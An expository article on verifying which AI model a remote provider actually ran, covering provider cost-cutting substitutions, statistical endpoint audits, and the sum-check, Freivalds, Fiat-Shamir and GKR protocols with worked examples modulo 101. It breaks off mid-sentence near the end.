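# Checking remotely run AI models with random polynomial evaluations, and what floating-point arithmetic changes

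## The problem of checking a model run on someone else's computer

Verifiable inference is the problem of convincing someone that a particular AI model produced a particular output from a particular input, when that person did not run the model and cannot watch the machine that did. Inference means running a trained model. The problem arises because most people use large language models through an API, an interface that lets a customer send a prompt to a provider's servers and get text back, but not see what the servers did to produce it.

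*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial APIs, lists ways a provider can save money without the user noticing. It can send the request to a smaller model when the servers are busy. It can quantize the right model, storing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. It can also skip some of the model's layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, cut the amount of reasoning before the answer, or return a stored reply to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions threats from parties other than the provider, including routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money and attackers who tamper with the text on its way out.

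Tests have found endpoints whose output does not match the model they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sampled text from 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of text from Meta's released weights. The test does not identify the cause, since a watermark or extra training would also shift the distribution. The results for unofficial resellers are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The study covers only three resellers, and Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is behind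 an endpoint but does not prove it.

Statistical audits of this kind are attractive because they need only text from the provider, but they are weaker against subtle or occasional cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a provider that reroutes only a fraction of requests. This is hard to detect because honest providers also change the distribution of text, through undocumented temperature settings and default prompts. Results on detecting quantization are mixed. In the tests in *KBF* (2026), no provider serving an 8-bit or 4-bit version under the full model's name triggered the audit. The paper counts this as robustness because it aims to identify the model, not the number format, but a customer who had paid for full precision might disagree. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses another probe and finds the same downgrade detectable,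 more so in larger models. Both audits assess an endpoint's behaviour over many requests, so they can't tell a customer where one particular reply came from.

### The claim to certify

That something else starts from a precise claim. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system that proves runs of openly released language models, writes it as

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the output, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r a random seed, the number from which the model draws its random choices. F is the procedure that turns the other three into text. The claim is only worth checking if the provider cannot adjust any of these afterwards.

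If the weights W can be anything, the provider is claiming only that some model would have given this answer, which is true of nearly any answer, including one from a substitute that costs less to run. The provider therefore has to fix W before the request arrives. It must also fix the constants outside the weights, such as lookup tables and rounding shifts, because they partly determine F. In Solberg's design, a public registry holds short digests of the weights and constants, released with the model, and the customer must never get these digests from the server.

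Even though the customer writes the prompt, the server can change what the model reads. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and the server can put extra tokens in front of the customer's question. If it adds a hidden instruction this way, the proof is about a different x. Solberg therefore has the customer convert the text into tokens and requires the full sequence to be visible, including the system prompt. Commercial providers usually want to keep their system prompts private, so Song has them commit to the hidden text in advance instead.

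The seed r matters because language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to probabilities that the network computes. A server that chose r itself could try seeds until it got a reply it liked, then correctly prove that this seed leads to this reply. Solberg derives r by hashing a fresh random number from the customer (a nonce) together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. A server can still refuse to answer until a nonce happens to give a convenient seed, so customers would have to count refusals. Fixing the seed also makes cheating much harder to hide. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, many outputs are statistically plausible for a given model, but a shared seed makes the computation nearly deterministic, with far fewer degrees of freedom.

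Solberg's claim also requires the output to end at a designated stop token or at the agreed maximum length. Without this rule, the first half of a valid answer would itself count as valid, and a server could save money by stopping early.

Even with all of this in place, the claim is only about which computation produced the text, and a correctly run model can still give a wrong answer.

### Prover, verifier and commitment

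A customer usually cannot make the obvious check, which is to run the model again and compare the results. The weights of many commercial models are secret, and Song notes that existing methods based on re-running need the weights, the complete context (including hidden prompts) and the seed, which the customer of a closed model never has. Even when the weights are open, running the model can require expensive hardware. Anthropic tested its proof system, FlashProve, on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The ordinary deployment used as the baseline occupied eight H100 data-centre GPUs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A customer who has that hardware available has less reason to rent the model. A second floating-point run may also differ slightly from an honest first one,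 so a mismatch would not prove that the first run was dishonest.

The customer can also rely on a third party for the check. Secure hardware can attest to the program it ran, but the customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer. Several independent parties can run the same model and settle disagreements, provided at least one is honest and all have the weights. Neither arrangement suits a single company that serves a secret model to the public.

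Another approach is to use interactive proofs, which *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied to neural networks early on, with a "lazy" cloud provider in mind that runs a simpler network than the one it sold. The prover, here the provider, runs the computation and tries to convince the verifier that the result is correct. The verifier, here the customer or an auditor, checks the result with far less work than the computation itself took. In SafetyNets, the verifier sends a batch of images and the prover returns a claimed classification for each. They then exchange several rounds of messages. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover has to give an answer consistent with everything it has claimed so far. A prover that reported a 5 where the network computed a 4 therefore has to stay consistent with that false value while answering challenges it could not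 predict.

Such a protocol is useful if it has completeness and a low soundness error. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover. Soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows. This probability comes from the verifier's random challenges and does not depend on how typical or plausible the false output is. Ghodsi and colleagues report a soundness error below 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion, for SafetyNets on networks of practical size.

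A verifier can achieve low soundness error by rejecting everything, but then it has no completeness. Floating point is a problem largely because it forces a choice between the two, since a check strict enough to catch small dishonest changes may also reject honest results that differ only by rounding. Completeness can also be slightly imperfect. Song's target is that an honest service should fail to produce a valid proof for at most one response in 2²⁰, or roughly a million.

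SafetyNets assumes that the verifier has its own copy of the weights, which it uses in the protocol's final check. When the weights are secret or too large for the verifier to store, a commitment can replace that copy. A commitment is a short published value that binds the provider to one set of weights. A common construction uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The provider hashes small blocks of the weights, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains at the top of the tree. Later, the provider can reveal any block along with the few hashes that connect it to the top, and the verifier can confirm that the block was part of the committed weights.

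A commitment to open weights can be fully public. Anyone can download the model and recompute Solberg's commitment. A commitment to secret weights must also hide the weights, and so must the proofs that refer to it. Such proofs are called zero knowledge because they reveal nothing beyond the truth of their claims. FlashProve has this property. Pogorelec reports that the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to Llama 4 Maverick, which it does once, and that the customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that checking a proof then takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU, without a GPU or the weights.

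### Two kinds of arithmetic

These protocols work in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) exactly, with every result also in the set. The standard example is the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by p.

When p = 101, 58 + 77 = 34 in this field, because 135 leaves remainder 34 when divided by 101. Likewise, 12 × 17 = 204, which leaves 2. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse. The inverse of 5 is 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1, so 3 divided by 5 is 3 × 81 = 243, which leaves 41. Multiplying back confirms this, since 5 × 41 = 205 leaves 3. None of these operations involves rounding. The modulus has to be prime for division to work. Modulo 100, for example, every multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, so none of them equals 1 and 5 has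 no inverse.

Arithmetic modulo a prime does not preserve the size of numbers. Modulo 101, for example, 2 and 204 are equal, so a prover could substitute one for the other unless something else keeps the true values small. Real systems use much larger primes, such as 2⁶¹ − 1 in SafetyNets. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹, which suits fast hardware but leaves little room for large values, since a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹. Solberg therefore has to attach explicit bounds to every step.

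AI models normally compute with floating-point numbers instead. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand of fixed length, and stands for

± significand × 2^exponent.

It is scientific notation in binary. The exponent gives the scale and the significand gives the digits, and because there are only so many digits, most results have to be rounded to the nearest number that fits. Double precision, the usual format in scientific computing, has a significand of 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The format bfloat16, common in AI, has 8 binary digits, which is between two and three decimal ones. (Each format stores one digit fewer, 52 and 7, because the leading digit of an ordinary number is always 1.)

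With eight significant binary digits, bfloat16 can represent only the even integers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In return, the format covers a range up to more than 10³⁸ in 16 bits. Neural networks tolerate this kind of rounding well, which is why the industry adopted such short formats.

### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of step. One kind is the matrix product, which multiplies a table of numbers representing the text so far by a table of weights or by another table computed from the text. This takes only multiplication and addition, but a vast amount of both. Solberg's main example, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, has 64 layers, represents each token by 5,120 numbers and widens that to 27,648 in the middle of each layer.

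The model applies three kinds of non-linear steps between the matrix products. Normalization rescales each token's row of numbers to a standard size, which involves dividing by a square root. Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, z₂, … into positive fractions that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(zⱼ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The model uses it in attention, the part of a layer that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. An activation function applies a non-linear function to each number separately. Qwen's is z / (1 + exp(−z)), which stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones. Square roots and exponentials are not finite sums and products, so they are much harder to express in a finite field than matrix products are.

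After the last layer, one more matrix product gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in this model. The simplest rule takes the token with the highest score. To sample instead, the system turns the scores into probabilities, lays them end to end along a line, and uses the seed to pick a point. The next token is the one whose stretch contains that point. The system adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A tiny numerical difference can therefore leave the text unchanged for a long time and then change one close choice, after which every later token may differ.

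So the claim y = F(W, x, r) calls for an exact function, the proof methods call for a finite field, and the systems that serve customers use rounded arithmetic that is neither. There are four main responses:

1. Replace the network by an integer model, a version in which every step is exact integer arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, and prove that version, as Sable and FlashProve do.
2. Keep floating point and prove each operation as the hardware standard defines it, rounding included, by describing its bits in the language of the field.
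3. Run the random checks on approximate numbers and build a tolerance into the proof, so that the verifier accepts a small mismatch.
4. Leave the native run, the floating-point computation that the serving system actually performs, as it is, and check pieces of it locally against a recomputed reference within a rounding allowance, as Song proposes in FlashProve-Next.

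## The Schwartz-Zippel bound and the sum-check protocol

Interactive proofs over a finite field work because two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points. A verifier that compares them at one random point will almost always detect even a very small difference.

Suppose two computers each hold a list of a million numbers, and the lists differ in a single place. Comparing one randomly chosen entry has a one in a million chance of finding the difference. Each computer can instead treat its list as the coefficients of a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and evaluate the polynomial at the same random point of a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. If the lists differ anywhere, the two values are equal with probability below 1 in two trillion, because changing even one coefficient changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

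### The lemma

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma gives the exact bound. The degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, so 7x₁²x₂ has degree 3, and the total degree of a polynomial is the highest degree among its terms. Let g be a polynomial in n variables over a field, with total degree at most d, and suppose g is not the zero polynomial. Let S be any finite set of field elements, and draw r₁, …, rₙ from S independently and uniformly. Then

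Pr[ g(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0 ] ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. Proof systems usually take S to be the whole field F, which makes the bound d/|F|. To compare two polynomials, apply the lemma to their difference.

With one variable, the lemma follows from the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. If g(a) = 0, then x − a divides g, so g(x) = (x − a)·q(x), where q has degree d − 1. Any other root b satisfies (b − a)·q(b) = 0. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and b − a is not zero, so b must be a root of q. Repeating the argument on q lowers the degree by one for each root, so g has at most d roots. A random element of S is therefore a root with probability at most d/|S|.

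This argument needs a field. Modulo 100, where 10 × 10 = 0, the polynomial x² has ten roots (0, 10, 20, ..., 90) although its degree is 2.

For several variables, the proof is by induction on their number. Let k be the highest power of x₁ that appears in the polynomial. The coefficient c of x₁ᵏ is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, with total degree at most d − k. If we draw the other variables first, then by the induction hypothesis c becomes zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If c is not zero, the remaining polynomial in x₁ has degree k, and the random choice of x₁ is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

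The bound can be close to the actual number of zeros even in small cases. Modulo 101, the polynomial x₁x₂ is zero whenever either variable is zero, so it has 201 zeros among the 10,201 points, and the lemma allows at most 202. But the bound no longer limits the number of zeros once the degree reaches the size of the field. For example, x¹⁰¹ − x is not the zero polynomial, but it is zero at every point modulo 101.

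### Who proved it

Several people who found the Schwartz-Zippel lemma are missing from its name. Lipton, who is one of them, recounts its history in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2009). He and Richard DeMillo published a version in 1978 for readers interested in software testing, and did not state it as a lemma. Richard Zippel and Jack Schwartz presented theirs one after the other at a conference in 1979, and Schwartz's journal article followed in 1980. All of them saw that random points work better than any fixed list of test points, which may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ. With 13 variables and d = 2, that is about 1.6 million evaluations, while a random test over a large field needs one.

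The versions differ in strength. Lipton credits Schwartz alone with the bound d/|S| and describes his own as the weaker dn/|S|. A reader replied under the article that Schwartz's paper contains a more refined statement and never gives the formula d/|S|. Zippel measured degree separately in each variable. If no variable has degree above D, his bound is 1 − (1 − D/|S|)ⁿ, which is slightly better than Schwartz's when all variables have the same degree. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (2015) points out that the theorem of DeMillo, Lipton and Zippel neither implies the Schwartz-Zippel lemma nor follows from Schwartz's results.

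Øystein Ore proved the case that matters most for proof systems, where S is the whole finite field, much earlier, in 1922. In the version given in *The Generalized Combinatorial Lason-Alon-Zippel-Schwartz Nullstellensatz Lemma* (2023), a nonzero polynomial of total degree d over a field with q elements is nonzero at no fewer than (q − d)·qⁿ⁻¹ points. Because of this history, some authors prefer the name "Polynomial Identity Lemma", as *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2024) notes. Kim and Tan formalized a version of the lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle in *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2023), so a computer has checked every step of the proof.

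### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The simplest use of the lemma concerns the operation on which language models spend most of their effort. Someone supplies three n × n matrices and claims that AB = C. Computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random vector r and testing whether

A(Br) = Cr.

With the brackets placed this way, every step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is much faster than multiplying two matrices. Computing the vector Br takes n² multiplications, multiplying it by A takes another n², and computing Cr takes n² more.

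If the claim is true, the test always passes. If it is false, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row i. Entry i of the vector Dr is then

Dᵢ₁r₁ + Dᵢ₂r₂ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ,

which is a nonzero polynomial of total degree 1 in the random numbers r₁, …, rₙ. By the lemma it is zero with probability at most 1/|F|. The size of the matrices does not enter into the error, and neither does the number of wrong entries. With r made only of zeros and ones, S has two elements and the same argument gives an error of 1/2, so it pays to draw r from a large set.

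For a small example modulo 101, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C matches this product except that it has 51 in place of 50. With r = (10, 3), Br is (68, 94) and A(Br) is (54, 75), while Cr is (54, 78). The second entries differ by 3, which is r₂ times the error of 1, so C would pass only if r₂ were 0.

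The saving is large at the size of a real model. In Qwen2.5-32B, one step multiplies a row of 5,120 numbers per token by a 5,120 × 27,648 weight matrix. For 4,096 tokens, this step takes about 580 billion multiplications. Freivalds' check takes about 276 million, which is about 2,100 times fewer.

The verifier still has to read all three matrices. The weights may be secret, and in the middle of a network, C is an intermediate result that the customer doesn't normally see. The sum-check protocol avoids this by turning a claim about a whole table of numbers into a claim about a single value.

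### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the protocol around 1990. It proves claims of the form

H = Σ g(b₁, b₂, …, bᵥ),

where g is a polynomial of degree at most d in each of its v variables, and the sum runs over all 2ᵛ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. Sums of this kind turn up wherever there are matrix products, because each entry of a product is a sum over the inner index. The verifier could add up all 2ᵛ terms, but the aim is to avoid that. The protocol deals with one variable per round:

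1. The prover sends H and a one-variable polynomial p₁(x). If the prover is honest, p₁(x) is the sum of g(x, b₂, …, bᵥ) over all 0/1 values of b₂ to bᵥ.
2. The verifier checks that p₁ has degree at most d and that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = H. It then draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim is now that p₁(r₁) equals the sum of g(r₁, b₂, …, bᵥ), which has half as many terms. The prover and verifier treat x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on.
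4. After v rounds no sum is left, only the claim that pᵥ(rᵥ) = g(r₁, …, rᵥ). The verifier evaluates g at this one point and accepts if the values match.

An honest prover always passes. In each round it sends d + 1 numbers, enough to determine a polynomial of degree d. The verifier does a little arithmetic per round and evaluates g once at the end, which requires either its own copy of the weights or a value that the prover proves against the commitment.

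Suppose H is false. The honest first-round polynomial s₁ satisfies s₁(0) + s₁(1) = the true total, but the prover's p₁ must satisfy p₁(0) + p₁(1) = H, so the two polynomials differ. Both have degree at most d, so they agree at no more than d points, and the verifier's random r₁ is one of those points with probability at most d/|F|. If r₁ is any other point, p₁(r₁) differs from s₁(r₁), and the prover enters the next round with a false claim about a shorter sum. After the last round, the claim is about a single value of g. The verifier computes that value and rejects if the claim is still false.

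To get away with the lie, the prover therefore needs a lucky challenge in at least one of the v rounds. The chance in each round is at most d/|F|, so the total soundness error is at most

v·d / |F|.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues state the classical result in this form in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, with |S| in place of |F| when the verifier draws its challenges from a smaller set S. The bound does not depend on the prover's resources, so it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

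### A lie modulo 101

Take g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 3), with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 6, 8, 9 and 12, which add up to 35. The honest first message is

s₁(x) = (x + 2)·3 + (x + 2)·4 = 7x + 14,

and indeed s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 14 + 21 = 35.

Suppose a liar claims that the total is 36. Sending the correct polynomial, 7x + 14, would expose the lie, so the liar sends 8x + 14, which passes the verifier's check because 14 + 22 = 36. The two polynomials differ by x, so they agree only at x = 0. The verifier draws r₁ = 0 with probability 1/101. In that case both polynomials equal 14, so the remaining claim is true and the liar can answer honestly from then on.

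Suppose the verifier draws r₁ = 10 instead. The liar's polynomial gives 94, but the true value is 84, so the liar must now defend the false claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 94. The honest second message would be 12x + 36, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 84. The liar needs values that add up to 94 and sends, for example, 22x + 36. The two polynomials again agree only at x = 0. If the verifier draws r₂ = 5, the liar's message gives 22 × 5 + 36 = 146, which is 45 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 5) = 12 × 8 = 96 and rejects.

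The liar's overall chance of success is 1 − (100/101)², or about 1.970%, while the bound vd/|F| gives 2/101, or about 1.980%. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) describes this strategy, in which the liar sends a function with the claimed sum in every round, as the best one against the standard protocol.

Without the degree check in step 2, the protocol is useless. Modulo 101, x¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every x except 0, so a liar could add 1 − x¹⁰⁰ to the honest message. The result adds up to 36, as required, and agrees with the honest message at every point except x = 0. The lie would therefore go undetected with probability 100/101.

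### Field size

A realistic matrix product might have an inner dimension of 8,192, so each entry of the result is a sum of 8,192 products. Since 8,192 = 2¹³, thirteen binary digits label the terms, and v = 13. Proof systems represent each matrix by a polynomial that has degree at most one in each variable and equals the matrix's entries at 0/1 points. The summand is a product of two such polynomials, so d = 2 and the error is 26/|F|. The prover sends three numbers in each of the thirteen rounds, or 39 in total. Doubling the inner dimension adds one round and raises the error only to 28/|F|, so the error depends far more on the size of the field than on the size of the matrix.

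| Field for the challenges | Number of elements | Error for v = 13, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integers modulo 101 | 101 | 26% |
| A 31-bit prime field | about 2³¹ | about 1 in 82 million |
| Integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 | about 2⁶¹ | about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Degree-4 extension of the 31-bit field | about 2¹²⁴ | about 2⁻¹¹⁹ |

Proving a whole network takes many such checks, one layer after another, and their error probabilities add up. In the 31-bit field, a thousand checks of this size raise the error from 1 in 82 million to about 1 in 82,000. In the extension field, the total error is about 2⁻¹⁰⁹.

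One remedy is to do everything in a large field. Some provers do this, including zkLLM and zkGPT, two earlier systems for language models. According to Solberg, both use the large prime fields that come with certain elliptic curves. A single element of such a field can hold any intermediate value of the network, but it takes up several machine words, while an element of a 31-bit field fits in one. Every addition and multiplication is also slower. *zkDuel* (2026), a study of sum-check provers on GPUs, describes the usual compromise, which is to do most of the arithmetic in a small field and draw the challenges from a larger field that contains it.

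An extension field is built in the same way as the complex numbers, which come from the real numbers by adding a new number i with i² = −1. Modulo 101, no number has 2 as its square. One can therefore add a new element X with X² = 2 and work with expressions a + bX, where a and b are ordinary numbers modulo 101. For example,

(3 + 4X)(5 + 6X) = 15 + 38X + 24X² = 63 + 38X.

Division works too, so this is a field, and it has 101² = 10,201 elements. The polynomials 8x + 14 and 7x + 14 still agree only at x = 0, but the liar's chance in the first round falls from 1 in 101 to 1 in 10,201. The original computation stays the same. A polynomial with coefficients in the small field is also a polynomial over the larger one, where its degree still limits how many roots it can have.

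Solberg extends the field of integers modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 with an element whose fourth power is 3. Each element of the extension consists of four elements of the small field, so there are p⁴, or about 2¹²⁴, possible challenges. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, builds the same extension for a different application and applies the soundness bound to it with a denominator of exactly p⁴. Multiplying two extension elements directly takes 16 multiplications in the small field, so provers delay using extension elements. In Sable, Solberg runs the first round of every sum-check on small-field values, because no random challenge has entered the computation yet.

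The extension does not prevent wrap-around, which makes 2 and 204 equal modulo 101. An equation that is true modulo p but false for ordinary integers still passes for every challenge.

### The order of messages

The bound vd/|F| requires the prover to fix each message before it learns the challenge, and the verifier to test exact equality.

The modulo-101 example shows how much depends on the order. Suppose the liar knows in advance that the verifier will draw r₁ = 10. It can then send

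92x + 73.

This polynomial is consistent with the false total, since 73 + 165 = 238, which is 36 modulo 101. At x = 10 it gives 993, which is 84 modulo 101 and matches the true value. The remaining claim is therefore true, so the dishonest prover can pass every later check by following the protocol. Such a polynomial exists for every possible first challenge except 51. A prover that can predict the challenge can therefore almost always get a false total accepted, and a larger field does not prevent this.

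In a live exchange, the verifier guarantees the order by waiting for each message before drawing the next challenge. The customer of an AI service would therefore have to stay connected through every round, and could not use the record to convince anyone else, because an outsider cannot tell whether the challenges were random or agreed beforehand. The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir devised in 1986, avoids both problems. The prover computes each challenge itself, as a cryptographic hash of everything it has sent so far, and then publishes the whole exchange as a single proof. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks.

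The message still comes before the challenge, because the challenge is computed from a hash of the complete message. If a dishonest prover sees the challenge 10 and then changes 8x + 14 to 92x + 73, the hash changes too, and the new challenge is almost certainly not 10.

The hash also has to cover the claim being proved. In the example, the verifier does not use g until the final check. If the hash leaves out g, the liar can send 8x + 14 and 22x + 36 in the two rounds, receive the challenges 10 and 5, and arrive at the claim g(10, 5) = 45. The liar can then choose a polynomial that fits, such as (x₁ + 84)(x₂ + 3), since 94 × 8 = 752, which is 45 modulo 101. The proof passes, although the true total for this polynomial is 72, not 36. For a language model, the hash must therefore include the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the output, or a provider could choose one of them afterwards.

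### Retrying offline

With Fiat-Shamir, the prover can no longer predict its challenges, but it can try again as often as it likes. In a live exchange, the verifier sees every failed attempt. A dishonest prover working offline can compute the hash, check whether the resulting challenge would expose its false claim, and if so, change its message slightly and start over without anyone seeing the failure.

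In the modulo-101 game, 100 first messages of the form ax + b add up to 36 and cross the honest line somewhere. Each has a 1 in 101 chance of hashing to its own crossing point, so a liar who tries them all has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The same lie would get past the first round of a live exchange less than 1% of the time.

An error probability can therefore be small enough for a live protocol but too large for an offline one. Suppose each attempt to cheat succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. In a live protocol with one attempt per second, a cheating provider could make 2³⁰ attempts in about 34 years, and its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 2⁻³⁰. Offline, it would need about 2⁶⁰ hashes to succeed, and Bitcoin miners together were already computing around 2⁶⁴ hashes per second in 2022. The error of 2⁻³⁰ that Ghodsi and colleagues report for SafetyNets applies to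 a live exchange, in which the client picks the challenges. With the same error offline, a cheating provider could expect to succeed after about a billion hashes.

Bitan and colleagues give the general rule. If the prover can compute Q hashes, each κ bits long, then up to a constant factor its chance of proving something false is at most

Q·ε + Q² / 2^κ.

The second term is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, which is negligible for a 256-bit hash. In the first term, ε is the round-by-round error, the largest chance that one random challenge lets a prover with a false claim pass the remaining checks. For sum-check, ε is d/|F|. With d = 2 and the 31-bit field, this is about 2⁻³⁰, so a cheating prover again needs only about a billion hashes. With the degree-4 extension, ε is about 2⁻¹²³, and even a prover who computes 2⁸⁰ hashes has only about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of cheating successfully.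 The rule treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is, so its guarantee is idealized.

This is also why a prover using a small field cannot simply run the protocol several times. Four live runs over the 31-bit field, one after another, have a combined error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵, because a cheating prover has to be lucky in all four. Offline, it can retry the first run until it succeeds, keep the result, and then work on the second, for a total of a few billion hashes. Repetition helps offline only if the prover must be lucky several times within the same round.

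The error budgets of current systems reflect this. Solberg reports a round-by-round error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. That figure takes into account a proof of work, a puzzle that requires about 2³⁰ hashes for each attempt at part of the proof. The challenges for Sable's commitment scheme come from a still larger field, of about 2²⁴⁸ elements. Song limits the error to 2⁻¹⁰⁶ per round for FlashProve-Next and finds that a field of 2¹²⁸ elements is too small. With that field, the numerator of the error (the 2 in 2/|F|) has to stay below 2²². Sum-check alone would easily meet this limit, but the design also has to prove that certain values appear in a large table, and the numerator for that step is about 2³¹·⁸. Song therefore draws challenges from a field of about 2¹⁹² elements, which allows numerators up to 2⁸⁵.

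### Exact equality

The other premise is that the verifier tests exact equality, and a larger field does not relax it. The lemma's proof counts only the points where a polynomial is exactly zero, not those where its value is small. A finite field also has no useful notion of "small". For example, half of 1 modulo 101 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101.

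The verifier therefore treats an honest prover's small arithmetic error the same way as a deliberate lie. If rounding changed the total from 35 to 36, the verifier would reject the result about 98% of the time.

Suppose the verifier accepted a mismatch of 1 in each check. A cheating prover could then claim a total of 36 and send the honest message 7x + 14, which adds up to 35. The verifier would accept the difference, and because every later claim is true, the false total would always pass. Larger lies are harder to analyse. Bitan and colleagues point out that in the classical protocol, a cheating prover either gets a lucky challenge and is safe or still has a false claim to defend. When the checks have a tolerance, the prover can also shrink its error a little in each round until it is small enough to pass.

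"Small" has a meaning over the real numbers, but the lemma still does not limit how often a polynomial takes small values. A real polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, yet it can stay close to zero over a whole interval, and the number of roots does not limit the interval's length.

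## Turning a neural network into polynomial claims

Sum-check proves a claim about one large sum, but a language model computes a long chain of tables, each from earlier ones. Arithmetization rewrites that chain as equations between polynomials over a field. This is easy for matrix products, but softmax and the other non-linear steps need a different kind of proof.

### One matrix product

Every table of 2ᵛ numbers has a multilinear extension, the one polynomial in v variables that has degree at most one in each variable and equals the table's entries at the 0/1 points. Take the matrix B from the Freivalds example, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and number its rows and columns 0 and 1. Its extension is

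B̃(y, z) = 5(1 − y)(1 − z) + 6(1 − y)z + 7y(1 − z) + 8yz = 5 + 2y + z.

At each 0/1 point, three of the four products are zero and the fourth equals the matrix entry. At other points, the value usually depends on all the entries. For example, B̃(5, 3) = 18.

A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. A 5,120 × 27,648 weight matrix, padded with zeros to 8,192 × 32,768, takes 13 + 15 = 28 variables. Solberg avoids this padding by cutting the weights into blocks of 1,024 × 1,024.

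Now let A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), hold the numbers the network has computed so far, one row per token, and let B hold the weights. The extension of A is Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y. Each entry of C = AB is a sum over the inner index, and the same formula holds for the extensions:

C̃(x, z) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, z) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, z).

Both sides have degree at most one in x and in z, and they agree at all 0/1 points, so they are the same polynomial. The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 values of y, which is what sum-check proves. Modulo 101, the check goes like this:

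1. The verifier picks a random point, say (10, 3), and evaluates the extension of the claimed C there. For the true product, C̃(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz, which gives 85.
2. The prover sends p(y) = Ã(10, y)·B̃(y, 3) = (21 + y)(8 + 2y), which is 2y² + 50y + 67. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 67 + 18 = 85.
3. The verifier draws y = 5 and computes p(5) = 64. The prover claims that Ã(10, 5) = 26 and B̃(5, 3) = 18, and the verifier checks that 26 × 18 = 468, which is 64 modulo 101.

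The claim about C has become one claim about A and one about B, each at a random point.

If the prover had put 51 instead of 50 in C, the extension would be off by xz. At (10, 3) it would give 14 instead of 85. The error xz is zero at 201 of the 10,201 possible points. At any other point, the prover has to send a wrong quadratic polynomial, which agrees with the right one for at most 2 of the 101 values of y. The wrong entry therefore goes undetected with probability just under 4% at most. By the same argument, the probability is negligible in a field of realistic size.

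This protocol comes from Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). The prover can multiply the matrices with any algorithm, and for n × n matrices the proof adds only work proportional to n². Freivalds' check also takes work proportional to n², but the verifier needs all of C for it, while sum-check requires only one value of C̃.

### From the output back to the input

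Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 how to chain such steps through a whole computation. Their protocol, GKR, works on a circuit arranged in layers, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before it. The prover announces the output. A sum-check turns the claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and further sum-checks repeat this layer by layer back to the input.

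If V is the table of values in one layer and U the table in the layer before it, then

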